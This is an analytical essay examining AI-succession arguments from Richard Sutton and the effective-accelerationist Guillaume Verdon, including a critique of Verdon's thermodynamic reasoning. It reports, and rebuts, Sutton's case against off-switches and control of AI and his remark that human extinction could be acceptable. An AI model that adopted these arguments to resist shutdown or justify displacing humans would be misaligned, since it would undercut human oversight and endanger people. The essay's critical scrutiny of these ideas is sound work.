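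The claim that the most intelligent gain power is doubtful among humans. The cleverest people seldom run countries, since power also depends heavily on armies, money, laws and loyal allies. The claim seems much stronger when the gap in intelligence is as wide as the one between humans and chimpanzees, and a superintelligence might be that far ahead of humans. Even then, gaining power over others is different from killing them. In Toronto, the Google researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas objected that the historical record holds "virtually zero instances" of smarter beings exterminating less smart ones, and Sutton agreed. This overlooks the many animal species that humans have driven to extinction, mostly by hunting them or taking their land and seldom out of a desire to eliminate them.

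The conclusion of Sutton's four-step argument can be uncertain even if each step is likely. If each step has a 90% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 66%. To be 90% sure of succession, Sutton would need to be more than 97% sure of each step.

The conclusion is also milder than the word "succession" may suggest. Sutton argues for displacement, but his four steps don't imply that humans die out. The successors might even be augmented humans, so someone who dreads rule by machines but would welcome cleverer descendants could accept the whole argument without alarm.

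### From "inevitable" to "welcome"

Even if all four steps are true, they are only about what people will discover, what they will build and who will gain power, and it doesn't follow that any of this is good. Death is inevitable too, and few people take that as a reason to be proud of dying. Someone who thinks human extinction would be the worst event in history can accept every step and conclude that extinction is more likely than they had hoped.

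Sutton sometimes moves from the forecast to the value judgement in a single sentence. In the UCLA abstract he writes that AI can be seen as the inevitable next big step for the universe, "in which case" people should embrace it with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". If succession were inevitable, courage would make sense, because people need it for bad things they can't avoid as well as for good ones. It would also make sense to stop trying to prevent succession and work on making it go well. But pride is appropriate only if the result is worth having, which doesn't follow from its being inevitable.

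The Wall Street Journal essay about people untroubled by human displacement, which Slashdot excerpts, gives another example. The essayist first noticed Sutton through a post asking why AI shouldn't be more powerful than people if it becomes smarter. In his fourth step, Sutton predicts that the more intelligent will get power, whereas the post's question implies that it would be fine for them to have it. The essayist accuses people with such views of believing that "might makes right". This is at least partly unfair to Sutton. He said in Toronto that he wanted to find approaches that avoid dominance, and he told Patel that succession could turn out well or badly and that how to feel about it was a further question. He then gave separate reasons for feeling good about it.

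### Sutton's reasons for pride

Sutton began by telling Patel that people have tried for thousands of years to understand their own minds, and that creating intelligence would complete that work. Many people who fear AI would agree that this would be a magnificent discovery, but they could still regret what people do with it. In his own slides, Sutton compares AI to the splitting of the atom, which led to "both atomic power and atomic bombs".

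Sutton then asked Patel to step back from being human and take "the point of view of the universe". He sees four great stages: dust gathers into stars, stars make planets, planets give rise to life, and life now gives rise to designed entities. Unlike some effective accelerationists, members of a movement for the fastest possible technological progress, he doesn't claim in the interview that the laws of physics favour the change, only that it is a great one. But a later stage need not be a better one. The universe will enter another stage after the last stars burn out, for example, and few people would consider that an improvement.

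Sutton thinks the new stage is better because we would understand the minds we design, so we could improve them faster and in new ways. Parents can already create intelligent beings, but they don't know how their children's intelligence works.

Sutton's idea that AI belongs to an age of design is hard to reconcile with the way he wants to build it. His 2015 slides distinguish design, in which engineers imitate how they think their own minds work, from "meta-design", in which they supply general principles and leave the rest to computation and data. He argued that meta-design wins in the long run. An engineer who follows that advice may understand how an AI learns but have little idea what it has learned. Sutton also expects people to train an AI once and then copy it, whereas a human child has to start from the beginning. He told Patel that replicating something means copying it without really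 understanding it. The AIs he hopes for might therefore belong to the age of replicators as much as to the age of design.

His remaining reason is kinship. We could regard AIs as our offspring and celebrate what they achieve, or we could decide that they aren't us and be horrified. "It's our choice," he said, though he found it odd that something people feel so strongly about could be a choice. If the facts leave us free to choose, a person who chooses horror hasn't made a mistake about AI that Sutton could correct with evidence.

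Sutton uses the same comparison to argue against controlling AI. He asked the Wall Street Journal's essayist whether, when you have a child, you would want a button to turn it off if it did the wrong thing. Most parents would be appalled. But parents don't need a button, because children grow up slowly, resemble their parents and live among adults who can restrain them. An AI might become too powerful for anyone to restrain. The comparison also assumes that an AI, like a child, has a life that matters to it, since switching off an AI that feels nothing wouldn't wrong anyone.

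Sutton makes a stronger moral argument in his slides when he warns against enslaving AIs. He defines a slave as someone who works for another against their will and would stop if nobody forced them. If an AI had a will of its own and we overrode it by force, many people would share his objection. But his definition doesn't cover an AI that wants to do the work, which is what developers trying to align AI with human values mostly hope to build. Some people would find contented servants more disturbing than rebellious ones, but they would need a different argument to explain why.

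### What Patel and Sutton disagree about

After Sutton finished his four steps, Patel replied, "I agree with all four of those arguments and the implication," but they went on disagreeing for the remaining ten minutes.

Patel began with humans, saying that future generations will be more capable than we are but that we might still worry about what they will be like. Sutton wondered whether Patel was thinking of the Neanderthals, who, Sutton said, gave rise to *Homo sapiens*. The example weakens Sutton's case, because the Neanderthals were mostly a separate branch of the human family and disappeared after our ancestors arrived, leaving a small share of their DNA behind.

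Patel's best point was that the Nazis were human, yet if we thought the next generation would be Nazis, we would be "quite concerned about just handing off power to them". Kinship with a successor therefore doesn't settle whether we should welcome it. Patel added that AIs might gain this much power very fast, and that we don't fully understand them.

Sutton replied that most people have no influence over who controls the atom bombs or governs their country. This is true, but it doesn't answer the objection. People with no power still have good reason to care whether Nazis take over, and those who can't choose their rulers often suffer most from bad ones. Sutton's reply is relevant only to the claim that succession would take away control that ordinary people now have.

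Sutton had taken the danger of unfamiliar minds more seriously a few minutes earlier, when he discussed AIs that send out copies of themselves to learn and then absorb what the copies bring back. He warned that the new material might contain viruses or "hidden goals" and could destroy the mind that absorbed it. An AI would be wise to inspect a returning copy before absorbing it, and Patel was asking that humanity take the same precaution.

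Sutton said a lot depends on how people feel about change. He thinks the present state of the world is "pretty bad" and that humanity's record, though perhaps the best there has been, is far from perfect, so he is open to something new. Patel replied that a Russian who was unhappy with the tsar would have wanted to know what kind of change the Bolsheviks would bring before supporting them. A bad record leaves room for improvement, but it doesn't show that a particular successor would improve anything, and it shouldn't count for much with people who expect the change to kill them.

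Sutton's warning against entitlement was more persuasive. He said people should avoid feeling that "we are here first" and that things must therefore always go well for them, and he asked how much control one species on one planet should have over the whole future. Arriving first is a weak reason for humans to control the galaxy forever. But an ordinary person who doesn't want to be killed by a machine isn't asking for that control, and a newcomer would want to go on living just as someone who arrived first would.

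Sutton added that it was "kind of aggressive" to insist that the future go one's own way, since other people want different futures and this would lead to conflict. He thought it better to work on local goals, such as one's own life and family. Patel replied that parents go too far if they plan for their son to be president, but are right to try to give their children good values in case they end up with power. He wanted AI to be given good values for the same reason, and called such values "prosocial".

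Sutton asked, "Are there universal values that we can all agree on?" Patel said he didn't think so, but that we teach children to be honest and to refuse harmful requests without having settled what true morality is. Patel has the stronger argument, because an AI built in Sutton's way will pursue some goal whether or not humanity agrees on values. Sutton had said earlier that the reward in reinforcement learning is arbitrary, such as winning for a chess program or perhaps nuts for a squirrel. Someone has to choose the AI's reward, and refusing to choose on humanity's behalf leaves that choice to whoever builds it. Sutton's doubt about universal values also suggests that he isn't counting on a superintelligence to discover the true morality, although he never rules it out.

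Sutton accepted part of Patel's proposal. He said that people might teach general principles and that, if there is change, "we want it to be voluntary rather than imposed on ...", which he called a very important point. If he means it, he has a reason to condemn any AI that takes power by force, and he and Patel disagree much less. But this is hard to reconcile with his forecast, because people can consent only to what they can refuse, and he thinks nobody can refuse succession. Perhaps he means that individuals should be free to choose how they take part, for instance whether to augment themselves. That would protect their choices about their own lives but give them no say over who ends up in charge.

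In Yicai's July 2026 interview, published in Chinese, Sutton described a project that comes closer to Patel's idea of upbringing, a "robot kindergarten" in Beijing where robots will learn by trial and error over months. According to the edited text, the aim is to treat robots as individuals who can grow, raise them until their minds mature, and guide them to join human society and serve it.

### "I think it would be OK"

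In October 2025 the Wall Street Journal's essayist asked Sutton whether he would be at peace with AIs deciding to wipe out humanity, a question Patel had not asked. According to Slashdot's excerpt, Sutton said there was nothing "sacred about human DNA" and that most species go extinct eventually. He said humans are the most interesting part of the universe now, but he could imagine a time when they no longer were. If humans really did stand in the way of a better universe, he said, "I think it would be OK".

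Sutton said that human extinction would be acceptable if our existence stood in the way of the best possible universe, but he didn't say that it does. His claim is narrower than the one Musk says he heard from Page, that extinction would be fine as long as AI survived. It is difficult to see how a few billion people on one planet could get in the way much, since the universe has room for billions of galaxies and a superintelligence that wanted space could go almost anywhere else.

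Even with that condition, Sutton's answer implies that a good enough universe could justify killing everyone. Most people would say that this is wrong even if a better universe followed, just as it would be wrong to kill one healthy person to save five others with the organs. Sutton also doesn't say who would decide whether the condition was true. If the AIs decided, his wish for voluntary change would protect nobody, since the people they were about to kill almost certainly wouldn't have agreed.

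This is Sutton's clearest recorded value judgement, and it is better evidence than anything we have about Page, because Sutton gave it to a reporter who asked him directly about the issue. But it was a spoken reply to a hypothetical question. A month earlier, without being asked about extinction, he had said that change should not be imposed on people, and he may never have worked out how the two statements fit together.

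### His factual case against fear

Much of what Sutton says in public is about factual questions. *AI fear exaggerated* (Shanghai Municipal Government, 2025) reports that he said in his Shanghai speech that fear of AI is "exaggerated" and that organisations and people who benefit from that fear are stoking it. A fear can be justified even if some people benefit from it, and Sutton, who would soon raise money for an AI company, benefits when people are less afraid of AI. His more serious argument is about how to make AI safe.

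In Singapore, Sutton said that many calls for safety are "really calls for centralised control". He expects that central authorities would either take too much power and abuse it or create pointless friction for everyone. He thinks everything good in the world comes from cooperation among many independent parties. He would therefore change AIs' surroundings, rather than their goals, so that cooperating is "the natural thing to do" for them. He also told Yicai that openness about frontier research makes misuse less likely, though he accepted that his company would need to patent some of its work in the short term.

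Central control is a real danger, because a government or company that alone controlled superintelligence could become a tyranny nobody could overthrow. People who fear AI often fear this too. But Sutton's alternative, cooperation, is vulnerable to the fourth step of his own argument. Cooperation comes naturally when each side needs the other or could hurt it. If AIs gain most of the resources and power, they may need nothing from humans and have nothing to fear from them. Sutton's business partner Khurram Javed gives a partial answer in Sequoia Capital's interview, arguing that the world is too complicated for any one system to learn everything, so there will always be many systems learning different things. That gives AIs a reason to cooperate with one another, but a weaker reason to cooperate with humans.

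Sutton also wrote in his slides that slavery fails in the long run and that "super-intelligent slaves" would become "super-intelligent adversaries". If he is right, even someone who cares only about human survival should oppose strict control of AI. Critics who treat him simply as a man who doesn't mind human extinction will miss these predictions about how AIs and institutions will behave, which experience with both could prove right or wrong.

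### How much of the dispute is about values

Patel agreed with all four steps, but his dispute with Sutton is partly about what will happen, as well as about values. The steps leave open whether the AIs will be kind, how quickly they will gain power and whether anyone can give them lasting values. Patel thought people could influence AIs' values, much as parents influence their children's, while Sutton stressed how little control anyone has. Mowshowitz thought Sutton wants people to choose a good future deliberately and steer towards it, which is a generous reading. Sutton did say that "we should try to make it good", but he spent more of the conversation explaining why we shouldn't try to control very much. Patel and Sutton would disagree less if they found out how well such steering works.

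Sutton and Patel would still disagree somewhat even if both knew that steering would work. Sutton would think it presumptuous for one species to decide the future of the universe, and Patel would want the change to be "positive for humans". Sutton's answer about wiping out humanity shows a sharper disagreement between them, or at least between Sutton and most people, because it assumes that extinction happens.

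Sutton is also sincere. He has made the same case calmly since 2015, so he isn't just dismissing a frightening forecast. He thinks a successor would be worth having for its intelligence, understanding, ability to design new things and perhaps consciousness. He is less clear about whether successors would have to enjoy their existence. In his Jacobin interview he mentioned consciousness only with an "if you will", and brilliant designers who felt nothing would fit much of his description.

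His choice of work is harder to interpret. He considers succession certain and has just founded a company to build the kind of AI he thinks will bring it about, so his willingness to do this work clearly doesn't depend on thinking succession unlikely. However, he thinks someone will build the AI anyway, and he expects succession to go well. NUS News reports that he called the outcome of AI development an "unalloyed good", only three months before he told Patel that bad outcomes were possible. To learn what his values alone would lead him to do, an interviewer would have to ask whether he would still build the AI if nobody else could and he expected humanity's successors to be cruel.

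## Effective accelerationism and the appeal to thermodynamics

Unlike Sutton, the founders of effective accelerationism, or e/acc, appeal to thermodynamics, the physics of heat and energy. They argue from it that technology, and AI above all, should advance as fast as possible. Their founding text combines a forecast of where the universe is heading with advice to help it get there, and a reader can easily mistake the advice for part of the physics.

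### How e/acc began

In May 2022, a pseudonymous Twitter account called Beff Jezos posted "Introducing effective accelerationism". The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* describes the name as a jab at effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and takes the dangers of AI seriously. Well-known investors, including Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan, soon took an interest, and supporters added "e/acc" to their online profiles.

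In December 2023 Forbes revealed that Jezos was Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google and had since founded Extropic to build computer hardware that makes use of thermodynamics. In an interview later that month (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*), he said he had written the movement's manifesto with a co-founder known only as Bayeslord. He wanted to start "a movement of viral optimism" to counter the pessimism about technology he had seen spreading online.

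Many of the movement's posts are jokes or half-jokes. Reason's *Guillaume Verdon* (2024) quotes Jezos saying that e/acc is building "the conduit for the thermodynamic god that created us". Verdon told Fridman that part of the fun was leaving people unsure whether e/acc was serious. A single post is therefore poor evidence of what he believes, but he has defended the main argument from physics seriously and at length.

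### What the founding text claims

*Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, which Verdon published as Beff Jezos in 2022, begins with the work of the physicist Jeremy England. Verdon takes this work to show that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more energy and turns it into more entropy. In his account, life arose because it is good at this, and evolution is a special case of the same process. Intelligence helps by letting living things spot patterns that lead to resources. Verdon counts capitalism as a form of intelligence too, because it directs resources to the companies and other groups that are useful to civilisation.

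Verdon concludes that governments should leave people free to experiment, since nobody understands a system this complicated well enough to steer it. He cites the biologist Ronald Fisher's theorem that a population's average fitness rises faster the more its members vary in fitness. But fitness in this theorem means success in leaving descendants, so it can rise in ways that harm people, as when bacteria in a hospital evolve resistance to antibiotics. There is a good case for experiment that doesn't depend on thermodynamics.

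The recommendations then take on a religious tone. E/acc is about "having faith in the dynamical adaptation process", and it aims to follow the "will of the universe". Verdon puts the second phrase in quotation marks, so he probably doesn't think the universe has a mind. But faith is odd to ask for if physics guarantees the result, as it guarantees that hot coffee will cool. People need faith when an outcome is uncertain, or when they have to trust that it will be good.

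Verdon also contrasts e/acc with transhumanism, writing that his movement has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate for intelligence and life". The substrate is the material a mind runs on, such as brain cells or silicon. Someone can have no allegiance to biology without wanting to be rid of it. But Verdon goes further in his next point, saying that he and some others in the movement are "post-humanists". They think that if consciousness is to reach the stars, it "will have to be transduced to non-biological substrates".

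Transducing a signal means converting it from one form to another, as a microphone turns sound into electric current. Verdon might have meant that people will upload their minds to computers, or that AIs built from scratch will take over from us. He doesn't say which, or what will become of people who stay biological. In this clause he accepts displacement and allows for replacement, but he doesn't claim that human extinction would be good.

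### The physics behind it

Entropy measures how many microscopic arrangements of a system's particles would look the same from the outside. Milk stirred into coffee has more entropy than the two had separately, because there are far more ways for the milk to be spread through the cup than to sit on one side. According to the second law of thermodynamics, the entropy of an isolated system almost never falls.

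Living things can build orderly bodies out of simple food without breaking this law because they aren't isolated. They take in energy, use some of it to grow and repair themselves, and give off heat, which adds more entropy to their surroundings than they remove from their own bodies. Free energy is the part of a system's energy that can do this sort of work. A system with no free energy left is at equilibrium, and little happens in it. A living body keeps itself far from equilibrium as long as it can find free energy.

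England (2013), in *Statistical physics of self-replication*, asked how much heat a living thing must give off in order to copy itself. His answer rests on an inequality that applies to any change from one condition to another:

β⟨Q⟩ + ΔS ≥ ln [π(I→II) / π(II→I)]

- I is the starting condition, such as one bacterium in a dish of food, and II is the final one, such as two bacteria and less food.
- ⟨Q⟩ is the average heat that the system releases into its surroundings on the way from I to II.
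- β is 1 divided by the temperature of the surroundings, measured in units of energy. Multiplying the heat by β gives the entropy that it adds to the surroundings.
- ΔS is the internal entropy change, which is the entropy of the system in condition II minus its entropy in condition I.
- π(I→II) is the probability that a system in condition I will be in condition II after a given time, and π(II→I) is the probability of the reverse in the same time.
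- ln is the natural logarithm.

The left side is the total entropy the change creates, inside the system and outside it. The right side measures how hard the change is to undo. If the change and its reversal are equally likely, the right side is zero, and the inequality is just the second law. If the change is a million times likelier than its reversal, it must create at least ln 1,000,000, or about 14, units of entropy.

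England used this to make predictions. In the 2012 draft of the paper, he considered an *E. coli* bacterium that divides every 20 minutes. A new bacterium is extremely unlikely to fall apart into the food it came from in that time, so the minimum heat that division must release is large. He estimated that the bacterium releases less than three times this minimum, which makes it remarkably efficient. He also calculated that a certain self-copying RNA molecule must release at least 7 kilocalories per mole to double in an hour, and the reaction that builds it supplies about 10. DNA lasts far longer, so it would have to release at least 16 to double that fast, more than the same reaction can supply. This fits an older suggestion that RNA came before DNA in the history of life.

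All these results give the minimum heat that a change must release. The inequality doesn't imply that matter tends to release as much heat as it can. Kolchinsky (2024) also points out in *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates* that the inequality holds for any system, whether or not the system copies itself, so it isn't specific to life.

Kolchinsky also disputes the usual reading of England's result as a universal law about how fast living things multiply and decay. England had to consider a bacterium turning back into exactly what it was made from. Kolchinsky argues that no organism could physically both multiply and turn back into its ingredients at fixed rates per individual, because the minimum entropy produced in making each new copy would then increase without limit as the population grew. Real organisms decay into something else, as when a dead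 rabbit turns into carrion rather than the grass it ate. Since reproduction and decay are separate processes, he concludes that no universal law connects their rates to heat. His criticism does not affect the general inequality.

Verdon relies more on a later idea of England's, "dissipative adaptation", which he and his colleagues set out in *Statistical Physics of Adaptation* (2014). When an outside source of energy repeatedly pushes a group of molecules, some arrangements happen to absorb more energy than others, and this can carry the molecules over a barrier into a new arrangement. They then lose the energy as heat, which makes it hard for them to go back. After many such changes, the molecules may end up in arrangements that look well suited to absorbing that kind of push, although nothing has copied itself and nobody has designed them.

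### Does physics favour intelligence?

Verdon told Fridman that arrangements of matter that are better at acquiring free energy and giving off heat are "exponentially more likely". In the equations England builds on, the exponential compares the likelihood of a process with that of its reversal. A dropped wine glass is far more likely to shatter than its pieces are to leap back together, but this comparison doesn't tell you whether anyone will drop the glass. *Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life* (2022) makes the same point about dissipative adaptation, which it calls "still somewhat controversial". A path that absorbs energy is more likely than the same path in reverse, but it may not be more likely than a different path from the same starting point.

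*The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, examines the equation England uses to compare two possible outcomes. The essay finds no mistake in the equation, but notes that heat is only one of four factors in it. An outcome is also more likely if it is closer to equilibrium, if the process leading to it is simple, and if the various routes to it release similar amounts of heat. These other three factors are rarely equal for both outcomes, so the one that releases more heat isn't necessarily more likely.

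The essayist describes a tree in a sealed plot of land that only light and heat can enter or leave. The tree turns sunlight into sugar and then burns the sugar, so nearly all the energy ends up as heat. If the tree died, the sun would heat the soil directly, with much the same result. A tree may be darker than soil and absorb a little more light, but so would a black rock. Mercury has no life, yet it receives and gives off roughly as much solar energy as the Earth does. We therefore can't predict whether a planet will be alive from how much heat it gives off.

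Getting from life to intelligence is harder still. Life on Earth was mostly single-celled for its first three billion years, and bacteria still flourish without brains. Verdon is right that intelligence can give intelligent beings access to energy that nothing else would use, as when people learned to mine uranium. But intelligence helps only once it exists and only in the right circumstances, so we would have to study those circumstances to know how often it arises.

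Verdon wants consciousness to spread, so even a strong tendency towards intelligence wouldn't be enough for him. He tells "AGI alarmists" not to worry about "zombies", intelligent beings that feel nothing, because they would be at a thermodynamic and evolutionary disadvantage. He supports this forecast with a single sentence, but England's physics has nothing to do with feelings, and a mind that felt nothing might even use less energy. The forecast is one of the most important in the text, because many people who would be glad to see AI successors settle the galaxy would be horrified if none of them could feel anything.

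### Does the universe have a goal?

Even if matter does tend to produce intelligence, it wouldn't follow that the universe is trying to produce it. A stone rolling down a mountain stops in the first deep hollow, whereas something trying to get as low as possible would climb over the next ridge if a much lower valley lay beyond it.

Verdon told Fridman that "the universe wants to produce more entropy" and that life helps because it seeks out free energy and burns it. He may have been speaking loosely, but his argument depends on the universe having a will for us to follow. Even if the universe did want entropy, life would be a poor way to produce it. The LessWrong essayist calculates that throwing a supply of nutrients into an ordinary black hole would create more entropy than feeding it to any number of generations of bacteria. Nobody in e/acc proposes throwing civilisation into a black hole,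 which suggests that they don't value entropy for its own sake.

More basically, England's theory doesn't apply to the universe as a whole. It describes systems that receive energy from outside, as the Earth does from the Sun, and the universe has no known outside source of energy. Parts of the universe can become more complicated for a while, but as far as physicists know, the whole is slowly running out of usable energy.

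Verdon changes terms when he moves from the physics to the aim of e/acc. He describes matter as turning free energy into entropy, but civilisations as turning it into "utility at grander and grander scales". Entropy is a measurable physical quantity, whereas utility is whatever is useful or worth having to someone, and it is not part of any law of thermodynamics. Few people would think a war and a harvest festival equally good, though the two might create the same amount of entropy.

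### From what the universe does to what people should do

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), David Hume remarked that writers on morality would begin with statements about what is the case and then suddenly switch to statements about what ought to be. He couldn't see how they deduced an "ought" from an "is", and philosophers now call this the is–ought gap. Facts still matter to ethics. If a child is drowning, that's a good reason to jump in, but only because we already think people ought to save drowning children when they can.

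To get from thermodynamics to a conclusion about what people should do, e/acc needs a premise such as "people ought to help the universe do what it tends to do". A commenter under Verdon's text showed what is wrong with that premise. Suppose your mother has cancer, and her doctor says he could treat her but that it would be wrong, because the universe wills that the cancer consume her and that the nutrients in her body feed younger living things. He then explains in detail how nitrogen passes through the soil. Even if his science were perfect, it would give her no reason to refuse treatment.

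The tumour itself is an even closer parallel. It captures free energy, copies itself and adapts to drugs, all in accordance with physics, so it would count as a success if growth were the only standard.

A defender of e/acc could reply that a tumour is bad at growing in the long run because it kills its host and dies too, whereas medicine helps civilisation to grow. This works for most tumours, but one contagious cancer has survived for thousands of years by passing from dog to dog. If it spread to every dog on Earth, it would have grown enormously, and we would still want vets to cure it. The defender could also say that e/acc only ever favoured the growth of intelligent, conscious life. That view is much more attractive, but its conclusion rests on the value of conscious life rather than on thermodynamics.

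The LessWrong essayist also points out that someone thrown out of an aeroplane can't choose whether to obey gravity. If the thermodynamic tendency were that strong, nobody would need to urge people to follow it. If we can choose whether to follow it, we need a reason to do so.

Verdon also appeals to self-interest. He told Fridman that "the options are to grow or die", and that people can either join the acceleration or get left behind. Hume's objection doesn't apply to this argument, because anyone who wants to survive has a reason to do what survival requires. Whether survival requires the fastest possible growth is a factual question, and there are historical examples on both sides. But the argument works only for people who want themselves or humanity to survive, and it gives them no reason to welcome a future in which something else survives instead.

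### Why it reads like a forecast

The word "favors" makes the value judgement harder to notice. Verdon explains in brackets that when he says the universe favours a future, he means it is more probable. But "favour" ordinarily also means "prefer", and by the end of the text he is asking people to share the preference. "Optimal" has the same double meaning. He writes that life's spread is "more optimal", thermodynamically speaking, and a reader who forgets the qualification will read it as praise.

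He tells people who fear AI that higher forms of intelligence will be "naturally statistically favored". Hearing that physics favours AI won't comfort someone who is afraid that AI will outcompete people. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, makes almost the same forecast as a warning, arguing that natural selection will favour AIs over humans and could lead to human extinction.

Readers' reactions also suggest that their views on e/acc don't depend on England's physics. In Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good*, the futurist Giulio Prisco agrees that people should align with the will of the universe and will eventually have to move to new substrates. He is more cautious about the thermodynamics, and suspects that explaining life and consciousness will take new physics. The LessWrong essayist rejects the thermodynamic claims, but would reject e/acc's conclusions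 even if those claims were right.

Verdon has another reason to present his hopes as forecasts. He thinks some beliefs are "hyperstitious", meaning that they become more likely to come true when people hold them. In his view, pessimists make a bad future more likely and optimists a good one. This is partly true, since investors don't fund projects they expect to fail. But a forecast meant to bring about its own success is partly campaigning, and readers should judge it with that in mind.

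### Verdon on replacement

By the end of 2023 Verdon was stating the value judgement openly. He told Fridman that an adaptive process based on thermodynamics "got us here", and that "that process is good and we should keep it going", which he called the core thesis of e/acc. This position is clearer than following the will of the universe because it explicitly depends on the claim that the process is good. But the process also produced smallpox and wiped out most of the species that ever lived, so the fact that it led to us is a weak reason to trust it with our future.

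Fridman asked Verdon whether he was concerned that AI would replace humans, if AI could carry consciousness forward. Verdon answered that people would most likely augment themselves with AI and live alongside AIs "not anchored to anything biological". He added that we might "dilute ourselves", and that the world would end up with whatever arrangement of matter grows fastest. He didn't say how he would feel if that arrangement had no people in it.

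When Fridman raised Hendrycks's argument, Verdon replied that customers choose which AIs to run and will choose useful ones, much as people bred wolves into dogs. This is a serious argument and explains why he isn't more worried, but breeders could always control their wolves. The comparison is less reassuring if AIs become much more capable than the people selecting them, or do most of the buying themselves.

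Verdon declined to give a p(doom), saying that the future is too chaotic for anybody to calculate one and that people's estimates are biased towards frightening stories. Yet he also said that the laws of physics make the future "better and grander statistically". These claims could both be true if the future is like a gas, whose pressure physicists can predict without tracking any of its molecules. But with that sort of prediction, we could at best know that something will grow. We wouldn't know whether humans will still exist, which is what people usually want to know when they ask about p(doom).

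Much of the interview was more human-centred than the founding text. Verdon spoke of a responsibility to the many future humans a larger civilisation could support. He said he would support work on AI safety if nobody else were doing it, and Bayeslord had written that e/acc considers such work valuable. Verdon most emphasised the danger that a few companies and a government would control AI and use it to oppress everyone else. But he also asked why free speech should belong only to "biological intelligences", and he thought calling human-like AI "general" was anthropocentric.

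In these statements, he accepts displacement and hopes that humans will share in what follows. It is unclear from them whether he would accept replacement. The AI safety campaigner Connor Leahy pressed him on his values in a later debate.

### Andreessen's human-centred version

Marc Andreessen, who co-founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, published his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" in October 2023. He listed Beff Jezos and Bayeslord among the "patron saints" of techno-optimism, and he shares their faith in markets and dislike of regulation. Like Verdon, he thinks societies must grow or die.

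But Andreessen wants growth for the sake of people. He thinks the Earth could easily hold 50 billion of them, with many more on other planets. He calls the combination of technology and markets perhaps the most pro-human thing there is, and writes that "all the machines work for us". He also believes in "overcoming nature" and putting it to use, which is almost the opposite of following the will of the universe.

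He can be this confident because he doesn't think AI will ever have aims of its own. In another essay that year, "Why AI Will Save the World", he argued that AI is mathematics and code that people own and control, and that it is no more likely to come alive and kill us than a toaster is. So he disagrees with people who fear extinction mainly about facts. If he came to believe that AIs would stop working for us, he would have a reason to change sides, given his own stated values. Verdon would have much less reason to, because the process at the center of his thesis could continue without us.

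Verdon encouraged supporters to make their own versions of e/acc, which he called forks, the programmers' word for modified copies of software. The best known is d/acc, by Vitalik Buterin, a co-creator of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. The "d" stands mainly for "defensive", and Buterin wants to speed up technologies that protect people, such as vaccines and secure software, ahead of those that could harm them. He takes the risk of extinction seriously and wants humans to keep control. Because Verdon, Andreessen and Buterin disagree this much, "e/acc" in someone's profile is good evidence that they want faster technology but very weak evidence that they would accept being replaced by it.

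### The movement in 2025 and 2026

The most successful part of e/acc was its opposition to regulation. Verdon objected to President Biden's executive order on AI in the Fridman interview, and President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025. That August, Andreessen's firm helped launch Leading the Future, a group of political funds with more than $100 million to support candidates friendly to the AI industry. None of this required belief in the will of the universe, since companies wanted fewer rules and the government wanted the United States to stay ahead of China.

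The US government has also come to share e/acc's dislike of effective altruism. Mathur (2026) reports in *P(doom)* that on 16 September 2026 an X account linked to the Department of War posted a picture of Trump with the caption, "the United States will NEVER be an effective altruist country". This shared dislike doesn't make the government post-humanist, because an official who wants American AI to win has no obvious reason to want it to replace Americans.

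Verdon himself has put more emphasis on who controls AI. By December 2024, Reason was asking him whether people need a "Second Amendment for AI", analogous to the American right to bear arms. Such a right would protect humans, so it would matter little if they were gone. But he hasn't dropped the physics. Hsu's 2026 interview *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism*, recorded for the documentary *Machine God*, spends more than twenty minutes on e/acc's "physics framework", after a section called "Accelerate or Die".

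## Debates in which the value question came out partway through

Guillaume Verdon had to defend his values at length when he debated Connor Leahy, who then ran the AI safety company Conjecture, on Machine Learning Street Talk's *Showdown Between e/acc Leader And Doomer* (3 February 2024). The podcast set no motion for the debate, which lasts about three hours. The two men didn't get to AI for almost an hour, and by then they had already argued about what growth is for. The debate was advertised as a clash about technology, AI policy and human values, but a listener might have expected it to begin with how likely AI is to destroy humanity, given the podcast's description of Leahy as a "doomer", slang for someone who thinks it probably will.

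### Leahy's questions to Verdon

The debate opened with whether governments should ever ban a technology. About fifteen minutes later it moved to leaded petrol, which poisoned children for decades before governments got rid of it. These questions were about danger and who should control it, and either man could have answered them without saying what he ultimately cared about.

Verdon had said that e/acc was about maximising free energy, and Leahy then asked whether it should therefore want somebody to collapse the vacuum. Physicists think that empty space may be a false vacuum, meaning that it is not in its lowest possible energy state. If so, a bubble of the lower state could in theory form and expand at almost the speed of light, destroying everything it reached.

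To answer this conditional question, people have to judge how good or bad a stipulated outcome would be, but they don't have to estimate the chance of a collapse. Some listeners thought the question was unfair, because almost any goal looks absurd if you push it far enough. A doctor who says she values health isn't committed to locking up her patients so that they never catch a cold. Verdon has less room for this defence, because he presents his goal as something physics supports, and the equations he cites contain no exception for horrible results.

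His better reply is that free energy is energy that can do work, and nobody could get work from a collapse that destroyed everyone. But that reply depends on someone using the energy, which raises the question of whether it matters who does.

About ten minutes after the vacuum came up, the two men spent 13 minutes on whether Verdon was aiming at growth itself or at something valuable that growth brings, and another ten on the gap between "is" and "ought". In his review of the debate, *On the Debate Between Jezos and Leahy*, Zvi Mowshowitz notes that Verdon briefly admitted to having terminal values, things he wants for their own sake, besides free energy and growth. The admission rules out the crudest reading of e/acc, on which a lifeless universe would be fine as long as it burned energy quickly, but leaves open whether human survival is one of the other things Verdon values.

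Mowshowitz also complains that Verdon kept going back and forth between a reasonable claim and a much stronger one. This makes it harder to tell what Verdon values, because a speaker who does this could sincerely believe either claim. Someone who thinks growth is usually good for people has no reason to welcome a world without them, but someone who thinks whatever grows fastest ought to win has little reason to object to one.

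The debate then went back to prediction and policy. Leahy and Verdon discussed AI, war, whether anyone should publish fighter jet designs, and whether new technology helps attackers more than defenders. They returned to morality for a quarter of an hour in the middle and discussed existential risk only near the end, for about nine minutes. The podcast's chapters on value, morality and "is" versus "ought" total 38 minutes, but no chapter title mentions humans being replaced.

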